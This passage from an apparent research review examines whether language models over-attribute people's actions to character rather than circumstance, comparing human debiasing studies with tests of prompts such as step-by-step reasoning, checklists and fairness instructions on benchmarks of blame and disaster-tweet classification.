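A language model can also over-attribute behavior to character if it assumes people are more rational than they are. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B simulate and predict people's choices, then compared the results with a large dataset of human decisions. In both tasks, the models' answers were closer to expected value theory than people's real choices were. Expected value theory says to multiply each possible payoff by its probability, add up the results for each option, and take the option with the highest total.

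An observer who overestimates how rational people's choices are will infer too much from each one. Suppose a stranger picks A over B, and you had thought them equally likely to prefer either. If people pick what they prefer 99% of the time, you should now be 99% sure that the stranger prefers A. If hurry, confusion and pressure lower that rate to 70%, you should be only 70% sure, and assuming 99% would make you overconfident.

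The same assumption can distort a judgment of the accountant even when the observer knows about the threat. Suppose losing her job would cost her $60,000, but her manager would actually dismiss only one in ten people who refused. The expected cost of refusing is then $6,000, and an observer who takes her for a perfect calculator will conclude that honest accounts were worth less than that to her. But a frightened employee may overestimate the danger, and the observer would then mistake her misjudgment of the risk for a low regard for honesty. If she put the chance of dismissal at 80%, she signed to avoid an expected loss of $48,000, so her signature shows only that honest accounts were worth less than $48,000 to her.

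Leaving the threat out makes the error worse, because a rational person with nothing to lose by refusing would sign only for some gain, and greed is the obvious explanation. The error arises when an observer doesn't know what the accountant believed and feared, and fills the gap with preferences. Assuming she is rational isn't enough to cause it, since an observer who knew her beliefs and fears could make the same assumption and correctly conclude that she wanted to keep her job. Armstrong and Mindermann's result from the previous section is the general form of this problem, because behavior alone can't show how much of an act comes from wants and how much from mistakes.

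People make the assumption too. Liu and colleagues used a second dataset to compare what models and people infer from someone else's decisions, and found that their inferences were highly correlated. The models matched how people expect others to behave better than they matched how people actually behave. This is consistent with the idea that models learn their view of other people from human text, more so than the physician study is. However, highly correlated inferences could still differ greatly in size, and applying these results to threats and orders is an extrapolation.

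### The missing essay experiment

The assigned-essay experiment would fill the gap that all of these studies leave, because it shows readers the same text with and without a constraint. No version with a language model as the reader appears to have been published. In the closest experiment, the model was the writer. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) recount in *Reply to Cummins et al* that GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, and its stated attitude to him then shifted toward the side it had argued. The shift was larger when the prompt gave GPT-4o an apparent choice of essay than when it assigned one.

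Critics attribute this to "context window effects". The essay is still in the text the model receives when it gives its rating, so it may shift the rating toward the essay's position. Lehr and colleagues dispute this explanation with new data. Either way, the result concerns GPT-4o's answers about its own attitude. It suggests that the words "you may choose" can affect how a model responds to an essay, but it doesn't show whether the model would discount an essay that someone else had to write.

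Researchers could test a model with Jones and Harris's design at little expense. They should use a subject other than Castro, since the original study is probably in any large model's training text and the model may simply repeat the textbook answer. Wu and Dreher recommend new or reworded scenarios for a similar reason. The researchers should also ask the model, in a separate conversation, how many people would write such an essay if an instructor told them to. Without that figure, they couldn't tell a model that ignores the order from one that rates orders as easy to refuse.

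## How do people correct for circumstances, and which prompts copy those methods?

Most debiasing prompts have a forerunner in psychology, where researchers have spent decades trying to get people to allow for circumstances. Whether a method is worth copying depends on why people fail to do so. One influential explanation is that people often know about the constraint but don't get as far as adjusting their judgment for it.

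In *On Cognitive Busyness*, Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988) divided the judgment of another person into three steps. An observer works out what the person is doing (categorization), infers a trait from it (characterization), and then adjusts that inference for the situation (correction). Someone hearing about the accountant would recognize that she signed a misleading report, think "dishonest", and then soften that judgment because of the threat. Gilbert and colleagues argued that the first two steps are mostly automatic, while correction takes effort. If so, anything else that occupies the observer should impair correction first.

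### Remembering a constraint without using it

To test this, they showed 47 students seven silent clips of a woman talking to a stranger. In five of the clips she looked very anxious. Half the students read subtitles saying that in those five she was discussing topics that would make most people uncomfortable, such as her sexual fantasies or a public humiliation. The other half read that she was discussing topics such as world travel and great books. Some students in each half also had to memorize the topics in order, which distracted them with the very information they needed for the correction. All the students then rated how anxious she was in everyday life, on a 13-point scale.

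| What the students had to do | Rating, relaxing topics | Rating, embarrassing topics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge her | 10.31 | 7.79 | 2.52 |
| Judge her and memorize the topics | 9.28 | 8.88 | 0.40 |

Students who only had to judge her made a clear allowance for the embarrassing topics. The memorizers made almost none, although they later recalled the topics better (11.79 out of 14, against 10.30). Among the memorizers who read the embarrassing topics, those who recalled the most tended to rate her as the most anxious. The same pattern appeared in predictions of how she would feel in new situations, such as noticing a run in her stockings during a job interview.

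In the second experiment, students listened to a speech for or against legal abortion, knowing that the experimenter had assigned the side. Some also expected to write and deliver an assigned speech of their own afterwards. Students who only listened rated the two speakers' true attitudes 3.3 points apart on a 13-point scale. Those expecting to speak rated them 6.4 points apart, so they inferred about twice as much from the speech, even though they would soon face the same constraint themselves. They remembered the speaker's side just as well as the others and were just as sure of their ratings.

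The samples were small, and the key result of the first experiment only just reached statistical significance. Gilbert and colleagues also concede that their data fit the idea of limited mental resources without proving it. But both experiments separate knowing about a constraint from using it, which matters for language models because a model that repeats the threat in its answer has shown only that it can recall the threat.

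The correction also worked in both directions. When the woman seemed to be squirming over foreign films, the undistracted students rated her as more anxious than the distracted ones did, because the topic gave her little reason to squirm. Similarly, the accountant's signature would be stronger evidence against her if her manager had promised to protect anyone who refused than if nobody had mentioned refusing.

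Insufficient correction is only one possible cause of the bias. Scopelliti and colleagues list three others. Observers may not know about the constraint, they may underestimate its strength, or knowing about it may change how they see the act itself. For example, an observer who has heard about the threat might see the accountant's blank expression as fear and conclude that she is timid. A reminder to consider the threat would help with the first of these three causes and do little about the second, and it might worsen the third.

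### What has worked on people

The idea behind consider-the-opposite prompts comes from *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), which traced several biases in social judgment to a failure to consider possibilities at odds with one's current beliefs. Its two experiments, with 150 participants, examined how people evaluate new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that brought the opposite possibility to mind. Both methods reduced bias more than asking people to be fair and unbiased did. Neither experiment examined how people judge why someone acted under pressure, so the result extends to motives only by analogy.

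Accountability has a more direct link to attribution. In a 1985 experiment, Philip Tetlock had people read an essay and judge its writer's real attitude, and told some of them they would have to justify their impressions. Readers who learned this before seeing the essay made more allowance when the writer had been assigned a side, but those who learned it afterwards did not. The timing suggests that accountability changed how people took in the essay, not just how carefully they reported a conclusion they had already reached.

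Corneille, Leyens and colleagues (1999), in *Judgeability Concerns*, found that accountability seemed to reduce the bias partly because accountable people declined to judge. They told 80 Belgian students that someone had been made to write an essay against euthanasia or against closing coal mines, but never showed them the essay. The students rated the writer's real view from 1 (totally against) to 13 (totally in favor), and could circle the midpoint, 7, if they felt unable to judge. Ratings averaged 5.6 among students who expected to defend their answers in a recorded interview, compared with 4.55 among those who answered anonymously. But when the study's stated purpose suited the essay topic, 50% to 60% of the accountable students declined to judge, compared with 10% of the anonymous ones.

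When a later group of 40 students did read an essay against euthanasia, accountability helped only if the researchers had presented it as a linguistics exercise. If they had presented it as a psychology exercise, accountable students inferred just as much from it as anonymous ones. Corneille and colleagues conclude that people control whether they express a judgment, depending on whether they feel entitled to make one. This parallels the worry about debiasing prompts, since someone who says "I can't tell whether she is greedy" may still think that she is.

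Training gives the largest effects. In *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), 243 people either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. Both covered three biases, including the fundamental attribution error. The video defined each bias, showed acted examples and suggested remedies, such as considering what in the situation might have influenced someone. In the game, players searched for a missing neighbor and judged other characters from little evidence, then found out how biased their judgments had been.

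| | Effect on attribution error, right after training | Effect on attribution error, eight weeks later | Knowledge of the three biases, before and right after (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 1.12 | 0.72 | 36 to 59 |
| Video | 0.38 | 0.52 | 35 to 69 |

The effects are standardized, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Every participant got some training, so part of the improvement may come from taking a similar test again. The comparison between game and video is more reliable, because Morewedge and colleagues assigned people to them at random. The video taught people more about the biases but reduced the attribution error less, so learning to recognize a bias is evidently not enough to avoid it. They suspect that the game's practice and personal feedback made the difference, though the game also took twice as long. Their score counts biased answers, so someone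 who had learned to blame the situation every time would presumably have done very well.

This result is more hopeful than those in *On the Robustness and Generality of the Correspondence Bias*, where neither training nor warnings eliminated the bias. Both findings can be right, since Morewedge and colleagues reduced the bias without eliminating it.

Training in perspective-taking has also reduced the bias. Hooper and colleagues (2015), in *Perspective taking reduces the fundamental attribution error*, gave 40 people a set of 30 puzzles before an assigned-essay test, and gave another 40 no training. In a typical puzzle, I have a red brick and you have a green one, and you have to work out what you would have if we swapped places. Everyone then watched a woman read out an essay for or against capital punishment, knowing that someone had assigned it to her, and rated her real attitude on a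 15-point scale. Ratings for the two sides were 8.35 points apart without the puzzles (11.85 and 3.50) and 4.83 points apart with them (10.05 and 5.22).

The puzzles had nothing to do with the woman or the death penalty. Hooper and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have made people more suspicious or careful instead of better at taking another person's view. *Perspective taking reduces the correspondence bias* (Gomide, Perez and Pessoa, 2024) repeated the experiment with 81 people and essays about meritocracy, gave the comparison group a general knowledge quiz, and again found a reduction. This makes it less likely that any preliminary task would reduce the bias, but puzzles about swapping places are also more confusing than a quiz and could still make people more wary.

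Another kind of training drills people in situational explanations. In *Consider the situation*, Stewart, Latu and colleagues (2010) gave white students 480 trials that paired a photograph of a Black man with a negative stereotypical behavior, such as arriving at work an hour late. On every trial, the student had to pick the situational explanation (a power cut had reset his alarm) over the dispositional one (he is irresponsible). Negative stereotypical words sped up untrained students' sorting of photographs of Black men relative to white men, but had no such effect on students who had done the training. These reaction times measure automatic stereotyping, and don't show that the trained students judged anyone's motives more accurately. The students also had to choose the situational answer whatever the evidence, which may be reasonable for undoing a stereotype but would teach people to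 over-correct when judging the accountant.

The last method changes only how people receive the facts. Scopelliti and colleagues asked 306 Americans to rate two fund managers. The first manager's fund had made money but done worse than the market, while the second's had lost money but done better. People with a strong tendency toward correspondence bias rated the second manager 0.88 points lower when they read the returns of the funds and the market separately. When a table also gave each fund's result relative to the market, the difference disappeared. People with a weak tendency favored the second manager either way. The table corrected judgments of skill by showing the result of a subtraction that the more biased people weren't doing themselves.

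These studies of attribution all measured ratings or scored answers, except for Stewart and colleagues, who timed reactions. None relied only on people's stated reasons, so they are evidence that the methods changed what people were willing to conclude. They provide much less evidence about whether people's explanations also changed, which is the easier change to observe in a language model.

### The prompts

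The table lists six kinds of debiasing prompt, each with a sample wording for the accountant's story. The last column shows which step in a human observer's judgment the prompt would fix if models judged people as humans do.

| Prompt | Sample wording | Step it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | "People often blame someone's character and overlook the pressure they were under. Avoid this mistake when you explain why she signed." | Realizing that a first impression needs correcting |
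| Step-by-step reasoning | "Why did she sign? Let's think step by step." | Making room for a correction before the answer |
| Checklist | "Before answering, check: Did anyone order or threaten her? What did she know? What would refusing have cost her? Could she have got out of it some other way?" | Noticing the constraints and judging their strength |
| Circumstances first | "First describe the situation she was in when she signed, without mentioning her character. Then explain why she signed." | Choosing a starting point other than character |
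| Rival explanation | "Give your first explanation. Then make the best case for a different one, using only facts in the story. Then decide." | Looking for evidence against the first impression |
| Actor's view | "Imagine you are the accountant and your manager has just threatened to dismiss you. What do you know, and what are you afraid of? Now explain why she signed." | Working out what she believed and feared |

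The warning resembles the part of the video that described the bias, but without the examples. It is also close to the request to be fair, which Lord and colleagues found less effective. It tells the model which mistake to avoid but not how to avoid it. "Let's think step by step" gives even less direction because it doesn't mention circumstances, but it has the advantage of not pushing the model toward either answer.

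A checklist is most useful when the model would otherwise miss something. The story already mentions the threat to the accountant, so an item about whether anyone threatened her adds little. Items about what she knew and what would have happened if she refused are more useful because they help show how strong the threat was. But a model could answer every item correctly and then fail to use the answers, much like the students who memorized the topics.

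Writing out the circumstances first may replace one bias with another. Corneille and colleagues mention work by George Quattrone and others in which people set out to form an impression of the situation instead of the person. Those people made the opposite mistake and read too much into the situation, so the starting point matters, at least in people. An account of the circumstances can also change how the act itself is interpreted, as in the example of the blank expression.

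The rival-explanation prompt is the only one of the six that explicitly challenges whichever answer the model gives first. The model has to argue for the threat if it first answered greed, and for greed if it first answered the threat. Arguing for greed would help in the version of the story where the accountant proposed the false figures a week earlier. The warning, the checklist and the circumstances-first prompt all encourage leniency, so they are more likely to make the model over-correct. A checklist could avoid this by including a question about whether anything in the situation made it easy to refuse.

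The actor's-view prompt has the weakest link to the experiments on people. Hooper and colleagues trained a general skill with puzzles and never told anyone to imagine being the speaker. The students who were about to give an assigned speech were in much the same position as the speaker they were judging, yet they made less allowance for the assignment. They were also distracted, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of sharing someone's position. The prompt can direct the model to the accountant's beliefs and fears, when an observer might otherwise explain her actions by her preferences. But the story may not include what she was afraid of, in which case the model may make something up.

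None of the six prompts directly addresses an observer who knows about the threat but underestimates it. A seventh could do so by asking, "Of 100 accountants with no wish to mislead anyone, how many would have signed under this threat?" The answer corresponds to the 0.6 in the earlier calculation. This prompt is the closest equivalent to the fund managers' table, although the table supplied the missing figure and here the model has to estimate it.

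### How far the analogy holds

No published experiment appears to show that a language model first infers character from an act and then corrects for the situation, and the way models work gives no particular reason to expect it. When a model starts its answer, the whole story is already in its input, so it can draw on the threat and the signature together. It also has no second task to distract it while it reads, such as rehearsing a speech or remembering a list.

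A method that helps people by freeing their attention may therefore not help a model. *Mindfulness Reduces the Correspondence Bias* describes three experiments in which a short exercise with a raisin, which trains attention on the present moment, reduced the bias in an assigned-essay test. There is no good reason to expect a prompt describing that exercise to do the same for a model. Accountability is a less obvious case. A model won't be interviewed about its answer, but "you will have to justify your answer" could still change its output, because people who expect scrutiny write differently and the model has learned from what they wrote. If that is how it works, the prompt might produce more hedging and more refusals to judge without improving the model's estimate of the person's character.

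A prompt can't fully reproduce training either. Much of the game's effect on its players remained eight weeks later, whereas a debiasing prompt has no lasting effect and has to be included every time. A prompt also gives no feedback. The closest it can come to the game is to include several solved cases, some where the constraint explains the act and some where it doesn't.

Step-by-step reasoning may help a model for a reason specific to how it produces text. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of text, so an immediate one-word verdict on the accountant leaves little room to work anything out. Writing the reasoning first gives the model more computation before it commits to a verdict, and lets it use the intermediate results it has written down. This resembles giving a busy person more time, although the person's limit comes from a competing task. The order of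 the writing could matter as well, because a model that opens with "she was greedy" has added that sentence to its own input, and what it writes next will tend to agree with it.

Something like distraction may affect models. Knipper and colleagues found more overattribution with longer, more detailed prompts, but their prompts changed several things at once. Gilbert and colleagues' first experiment would be easy to adapt into a cleaner test. One group of prompts would give the accountant's story and ask how likely she is to mislead investors for gain. Another would also tell the model to memorize the manager's exact words and repeat them after its answer. If the second group's estimates moved back toward those for an accountant whom nobody had threatened, models would share the human weakness of remembering a constraint without using it. If they didn't move, there would be less reason to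 borrow methods that give people time or attention, and more reason to ask directly how many honest people would have signed.

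## Do step-by-step reasoning, checklists and added context improve the judgment?

Researchers have tested these prompts on questions of blame, tweets sent during disasters, and a mixed set of cognitive biases. Most gains are a few percentage points, and some models get worse. Almost none of this work measures motive attribution, so it shows more about how such prompts affect a model's judgments in general than about how they would affect its judgment of the accountant.

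### Four prompts for judging blame

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, asking 32 models 7,639 questions about people involved in something that went wrong. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader and a soldier under the leader's command both know about the workers, but the leader orders a strike on that building anyway, and the strike injures the workers. The model rates each person's responsibility as high, medium, low or none, then answers separate questions about how much blame each deserves.

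Nearly two thirds of the questions come from invented stories like this one. The rest come from Reddit posts in which users described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote these posts as short third-person stories. Two experts in social psychology independently labeled an initial set of 8,800 questions, and Yu and colleagues kept only those on which the experts agreed.

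Responsibility here means how far someone is answerable for the outcome, and blame means how much moral criticism they deserve once excuses are considered. Neither is a motive. A reader could blame the soldier only a little, because of the order, without knowing whether the soldier cared about the workers.

Each model answered under four prompts. The table gives averages over all models and both kinds of question. The last column covers only the invented stories. It shows how closely the model's ranking of the people in each story matched the experts' ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

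| Prompt | What the model had to do | Same label as the experts | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Give a label and nothing else | 40.45% | 0.373 |
| Step by step | Analyze the scenario, then answer | 43.13% | 0.397 |
| Self-review | Answer, look for missed facts, then revise | 40.33% | 0.337 |
| Checklist | Analyze five factors, then answer | 41.93% | 0.387 |

The checklist prompt told the model to "analyze the case using these five dimensions: intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, controllability, and obligation". In the accountant's case, a model might reply that she signed deliberately, that the threat limited her freedom, that she knew the report would mislead people, that she could have refused, and that accurate accounts were part of her job. Those replies help determine how much to blame her, but they don't show whether she is greedy.

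The checklist scored about 1.5 points higher than direct answers. But it also made the model write out an analysis, so a fair test of the five factors is to compare the checklist with plain step-by-step reasoning, which scored 1.2 points higher than the checklist. On average, naming the factors added no benefit beyond that of reasoning.

Self-review did no better than direct answers, and it gave the worst rankings. It had the model give a first answer with only a brief reason, and the model may then have kept that answer. Some smaller models did much worse with self-review. For example, GLM-4 9B's ranking agreement on responsibility fell from 0.426 with direct answers to 0.193 with self-review.

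All of these averages are low. A program that ignored the story and always gave the most common label scored about 41% on responsibility and 31% on blame. The 32 models, some of them very small, averaged 43.10% and 39.82%. The best model, Grok 4.3, scored 58% across both kinds of question.

### Which models gained and which lost

The averages also hide large differences between models. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the experts' labels.

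| Model and question | Direct | Step by step | Self-review | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5, blame | 51.14 | 55.80 | 49.68 | 58.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, responsibility | 49.91 | 55.94 | 51.10 | 52.65 |
| GPT-oss-120B, responsibility | 54.33 | 53.89 | 53.45 | 54.64 |
| Gemma 3 27B, blame | 45.57 | 45.23 | 43.14 | 40.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B, responsibility | 47.24 | 49.86 | 46.42 | 43.80 |
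| Gemma 3 1B, responsibility | 16.07 | 39.07 | 34.75 | 36.61 |

With the checklist, Kimi-K2.5 gained 7.3 points on blame and did better than with step-by-step reasoning alone. DeepSeek-R1-70B lost 3.4 points on responsibility and, under the checklist, failed to give a usable answer to about one question in ten. Yu and colleagues leave unusable answers out of their accuracy figures. If those answers counted as wrong, DeepSeek-R1-70B's score would fall from 47.2% to 39.2%.

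Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's published score on responsibility from 36.1% to 39.9%, but the model gave no usable answer to 12% of the questions. The same adjustment, counting those questions as wrong, lowers the score to 35.0% and removes the gain.

Gemma 3 1B made the largest gain in the table, but it probably didn't get better at judging people. Its ranking agreement on responsibility rose only from 0.072 to 0.107, so it still could hardly rank the people in a story by how responsible they were. It may have just started giving the more common labels. Without this model, the average gain from step-by-step reasoning would be about 2.3 points instead of 2.7.

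One possible reason the checklist makes a model worse is that the prompt doesn't define its terms. Yu and colleagues use "intention" to mean doing the act deliberately, whether or not the person wanted the harm. By that definition, the platoon leader and the accountant both acted intentionally. A model that takes "intention" to mean wanting the harm might answer "no" for both of them and then judge them too leniently. Adding the definitions to the prompt would test this guess.

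### Did the "direct" models reason anyway?

In the direct prompt, Yu and colleagues told models not to provide any reasoning. That controls what appears in the answer, but many recent models first produce separate reasoning that the user may never see. Yu and colleagues don't report whether they switched this off, so some "direct" answers may have involved reasoning.

Some of the scores fit that suspicion. OpenAI trained the GPT-oss models to reason before answering, and GPT-oss-120B scored within about two points of its direct score under every prompt, on both responsibility and blame. Two models without such training gained more from step-by-step reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B gained 6.0 points on responsibility and 4.8 on blame, and GLM-4 9B gained 8.4 and 10.2.

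DeepSeek-R1-70B doesn't fit this explanation, because its developer also trained it to reason first, yet it gained 6.1 points on blame when the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis. It therefore remains unclear whether several "direct" models reasoned unseen. If they did, the average gain of 2.7 points understates how much reasoning helps a model that would otherwise answer at once, and "Let's think step by step" would help little when a model already reasons first.

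### What agreement with experts can show

A higher score on this benchmark means closer agreement with two experts, but not necessarily less bias, because the experts may share the bias. For instance, a model graded on how closely it matched Jones and Harris's readers would get full marks only by repeating their apparent error. Experts in social psychology have presumably heard of that error, so they may be less prone to it than most people or may over-correct for it, but nobody measured either possibility.

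Yu and colleagues asked the experts, when judging blame, to consider whether the person acted intentionally, knowingly, voluntarily or against an obligation, and whether there were excuses. The checklist is almost the same as these instructions, so it also gave the model a hint about how the experts had worked. A better score could therefore come from the hint instead of from better judgment, which makes it more surprising that the checklist did poorly against plain reasoning.

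Yu and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the disputed questions probably also made the test easier. Careful people are most likely to disagree when an excuse is real but partial, such as a threat that many honest people would have resisted. A model that over-attributes motives would do the most harm in those cases.

The physician study also showed that a model can agree with people about a person's conduct without agreeing about motives. Even a high correlation with people's ratings of character can hide a problem. Wu and Dreher found that Llama 3.1 8B's average ratings of the physician's character correlated at 0.92 with people's across the four endings, but the model rated a physician who kept quiet (4.09) almost the same as one who went to the newspaper (4.08).

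### People acting under orders

Some of the invented stories, like the artillery strike, involve a chain of command, and these come closest to the accountant's situation. Yu and colleagues tested nine models through their developers' online services. On responsibility, the models' ranking agreement was lower in chain-of-command stories (0.21 to 0.32) than in stories without a chain of command or a supervisor (0.50 to 0.68). The experts also agreed with each other somewhat less in these stories, so part of the drop may reflect harder questions.

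The pattern is less consistent for blame. GPT-5-mini chose the experts' label about as often with a chain of command (44.68%) as without a commander or supervisor (44.66%). Gemini 3.5 Flash chose it more often with a chain of command (57.71% against 52.65%), while Kimi-K2.5 chose it less often (49.00% against 55.36%).

Across both the invented stories and the Reddit ones, Kimi-K2.5 matched the experts on responsibility 68.38% of the time for people who acted freely, but only 55.96% of the time for people acting under orders or pressure. GPT-5-mini showed a similar gap (70.13% and 59.22%). Both models showed almost no gap on blame. The two groups of people appear in different stories, so the pressure itself may not explain the difference.

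None of this shows whether models were too hard on people under orders. If the experts chose "medium" for the soldier, answers of "high" and "no" counted as equally wrong. The command-chain scores also combine the soldier with the general who gave the order. Both breakdowns average all four prompts, so they can't show whether asking about voluntariness helped. Yu and colleagues could answer both questions from their existing data by reporting, for subordinates alone, how far each prompt's answers fell above or below the experts' labels.

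### Writing down the goal or the context first

Salemi and colleagues went further than a list of topics and had the model write down the relevant information before reasoning. The model first reads a tweet from a disaster and writes a note giving either the author's goal or a short summary of the tweet. It then gets the tweet again, with the note as a hint, reasons step by step, and picks a category.

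They used the goal to decide whether the author was seeking or offering help. They used the summary, which they treat as the tweet's context, to decide whether a tweet concerned donations and volunteering, damaged infrastructure, or affected people. For example, someone new to Calgary tweeted about helping to clean up after a flood and added "Amazing support." With step-by-step reasoning alone, the model took the author for a flood victim. After writing that a newcomer was helping with the cleanup and was impressed by the community, it correctly chose donations and volunteering.

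Salemi and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones. Zero-CoT is plain step-by-step reasoning. Self-Debias prompts the model for an answer, then prompts it again with "Remove bias from your answer by answering the question again with the category only". The scores below run from 0 to 100, reflect both missed cases and false alarms, and give rare categories as much weight as common ones.

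| Model, task and event (English tweets) | Zero-CoT | Self-Debias | Goal or summary first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, seeking or offering help, Lilac fire | 80.8 | 79.6 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3, seeking or offering help, Thomas fire | 82.5 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| Mistral, seeking or offering help, Lilac fire | 77.6 | 74.0 | 81.8 |
| Mistral, seeking or offering help, Thomas fire | 79.4 | 79.2 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3, topic, Alberta flood | 74.0 | 75.7 | 79.3 |
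| Mistral, topic, Alberta flood | 81.0 | 79.1 | 82.8 |

The method beat Zero-CoT in every row, with a larger lead when the note described the author's goal. Results in other languages were less consistent. Self-Debias was slightly better than the full method at recognizing requests for help in Spanish tweets about an earthquake in Chile, scoring 72.1 against 70.9 with Llama 3 and 72.4 against 71.0 with Mistral. A third model, Gemma, improved from 51.7 to 65.4 on tweets in Haitian Creole.

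The content of the notes seems to matter, not only the act of writing them. On the Lilac tweets, Llama 3 scored 80.8 without notes, 84.5 with notes written by another model, and 88.7 with its own. Gemma scored higher on the same tweets with another model's notes (86.0) than with its own (83.8).

To check whether the models were inventing things in their notes, Salemi and colleagues had people review a sample of 60 notes per model for each task. They found about 98% of the notes consistent with the tweet and between 85% and 95% helpful. That is reassuring, but a tweet is short and its goal is usually easy to identify. A prompt to describe everything that might have influenced the accountant would leave far more room for invention.

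### Was it attribution bias?

Salemi and colleagues conclude that the models had a "social-attribution bias", by which they mean relying too much or too little on either the person or the circumstances. But they measured it only through classification scores, so any misreading of a tweet counts as bias. The Calgary mistake looks like ordinary misunderstanding, because the model didn't blame the newcomer's character or overlook any pressure on the newcomer to act.

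The goal is also close to the answer. Writing "the user wants to connect horse owners with shelter" nearly settles that the user is offering help. Asking for the goal first may be good prompt design, since it splits one question into two easier ones, but it would improve the score even if the model had no bias about people. Each task got only one kind of note, so the results can't show that the first task needed goals and the second needed context, because a summary might have helped with both.

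In a smaller test, the same researchers asked each of the three models 200 times whether disposition or situation mattered more for working out what a tweet's author intended. They defined disposition as the right answer, but all three models chose it too rarely, which is the reverse of dispositional over-attribution. This is weak evidence, because a model may not perform a task the way it describes it, but it is another reason not to assume that a prompt should always push a model toward circumstances.

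All three models were also small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A stronger model may identify the author's goal without writing it down first, so the benefit could shrink or disappear.

### Asking the model to be fair

Many debiasing prompts only tell the model to be careful, objective or fair. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts of this type on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and the effect depended heavily on the task. Accuracy rose by 5.9 points on questions about social stereotypes and fell by 4.4 points on a set of judgment tasks.

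In a typical stereotype question, someone invites a British friend and a Japanese friend to a gathering, and the model has to say which one was rude. The story doesn't include that information, so the correct answer is "unknown." The debiasing prompt told the model to use only the given facts, avoid stereotypes, and "Say 'Unknown' if unsure." A model that answered "unknown" to every question of this kind would score 100%, so the improvement may show only that the models followed that last instruction.

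The same instruction may or may not help in the accountant's case. A model might reply that it can't tell whether she is greedy, much as the students whom Corneille and colleagues held accountable declined to judge the essay writer. That reply is sensible for the basic story, but if she had proposed the false figures a week before the threat, the model would be ignoring evidence about her.

The judgment tasks come from Malberg and colleagues' collection, and most concern forecasts, money and risk. In one, the model plays a marketing manager and estimates the chance that a new line of eco-friendly cleaning products will succeed. A second version adds that a competitor recently succeeded with a similar line. Huang and colleagues count the second answer as correct if it matches the first. But a competitor's success is evidence about the market, so a careful manager might well raise the estimate.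 The debiasing prompt told models to "base your decision only on the objective facts", which could lead them to give that evidence more weight and lose marks as a result. Part of the 4.4-point loss may therefore come from the scoring.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction interfered with useful rules of thumb, especially on financial questions. The largest drop, 21 points, was on a test of whether the model overvalues getting money sooner.

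One of the 30 judgment tests, the actor-and-observer test of the fundamental attribution error, is about motive attribution, though neither set of questions as a whole is. Accuracy on that test rose from 55.5% to 60.1% with the debiasing prompt. With 100 pairs of questions and three models, that is about 14 more correct answers out of 300, and chance could produce a difference of that size. It was also one of the five best results among the 30 tests, and some of 30 tests will improve by luck. The test also has the weakness described earlier, that a model can score well by blaming character equally in both roles.

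Two other tests in the set also concern judgments of people. Accuracy rose by 7.0 points on the test for favoring members of one's own group, but fell by 13.4 points on the test for the halo effect, in which one good or bad impression of a person influences the judgment of everything else about them. A model makes a similar mistake when it concludes from a single signature that the accountant is a bad person, so the drop is a reason not to expect fairer verdicts from adding "be objective" to a prompt.

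These results are in line with Lord and colleagues' experiments on people, where a request to be fair was the less effective remedy.

### Facts and fairness

The clearest gains came when a model had to write down something specific that the answer depended on, such as what the author of a tweet wanted. A request for fairness doesn't require this. A model that has misread a tweet has no indication of the error, and an instruction to "remove bias" doesn't specify what to check. The stereotype prompt did better, but it included a rule about when to answer "Unknown", which may have helped more than the appeal to fairness.

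Yu and colleagues' checklist complicates this explanation, because it also directs the model to relevant facts but did worse than plain reasoning. It lists five factors and leaves the model to work out whether each one applies. The model may misjudge which factors apply, or identify them correctly and then weigh them badly.

One of the simple programs Yu and colleagues used for comparison helps separate these two failures. It received the benchmark's own values for the five factors (whether the person acted freely, knew the risk, and so on) instead of reading the stories, and applied a fixed rule based on attribution theory. On blame, it matched the experts 46.91% of the time, well above the models' average. On responsibility, it matched them only 33.52% of the time, less than a program that always gave the most common label. Having the right facts seems to help a good deal with blame, but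 a poor rule for weighing them can cancel that benefit.

The obvious next experiment is to put those values in the prompt. One group of prompts would name the factors, as the checklist did, and another would give their values, stating that the soldier knew about the workers, was acting under orders, and could not stop the strike. A large improvement from adding the values would mean the models had been failing to find the facts, while little change would mean they had been failing to weigh them.

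In the accountant's case, weighing the threat is probably harder than noticing it, because the story states it. None of these studies asked a model to estimate how many honest people would give in to that kind of pressure.

A prompt that asks a model to extract facts also influences which facts it extracts. Salemi and colleagues asked for the author's goal because they knew their task was about goals. Nobody knows in advance whether the accountant's wishes or the threat explains more of what she did. "Write down her goal" would push the model toward her disposition, and "describe her situation" would push it toward the threat. A more neutral prompt would have the model list what the story states about both her goal and her situation, copy the sentence that supports each item, and leave blank whatever the story doesn't mention. In the basic story, the model would list only her signature as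 evidence of greed. In the version where she proposed the false figures herself, it would also list the proposal.

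## Does arguing the other side help?

A model given a list of facts for and against greed must still weigh them, and if it has already settled on "greedy", it may weigh them to fit that answer. A consider-the-opposite prompt is meant to prevent this by making the model argue for a rival explanation before it answers. Lord and colleagues used the same idea successfully with people. With language models, it tends to work when the model can check the rival explanation against evidence, and results are mixed or poor when it can't. No published experiment appears to have tried it on human motives, and the tests so far concern failed software tasks, number puzzles, factual questions and probability estimates.

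*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. It studies AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps, often alongside other models. When a task fails, the agents have to work out why before they can fix it. The results therefore concern the actor-observer asymmetry in how agents judge the causes of an agent's failure.

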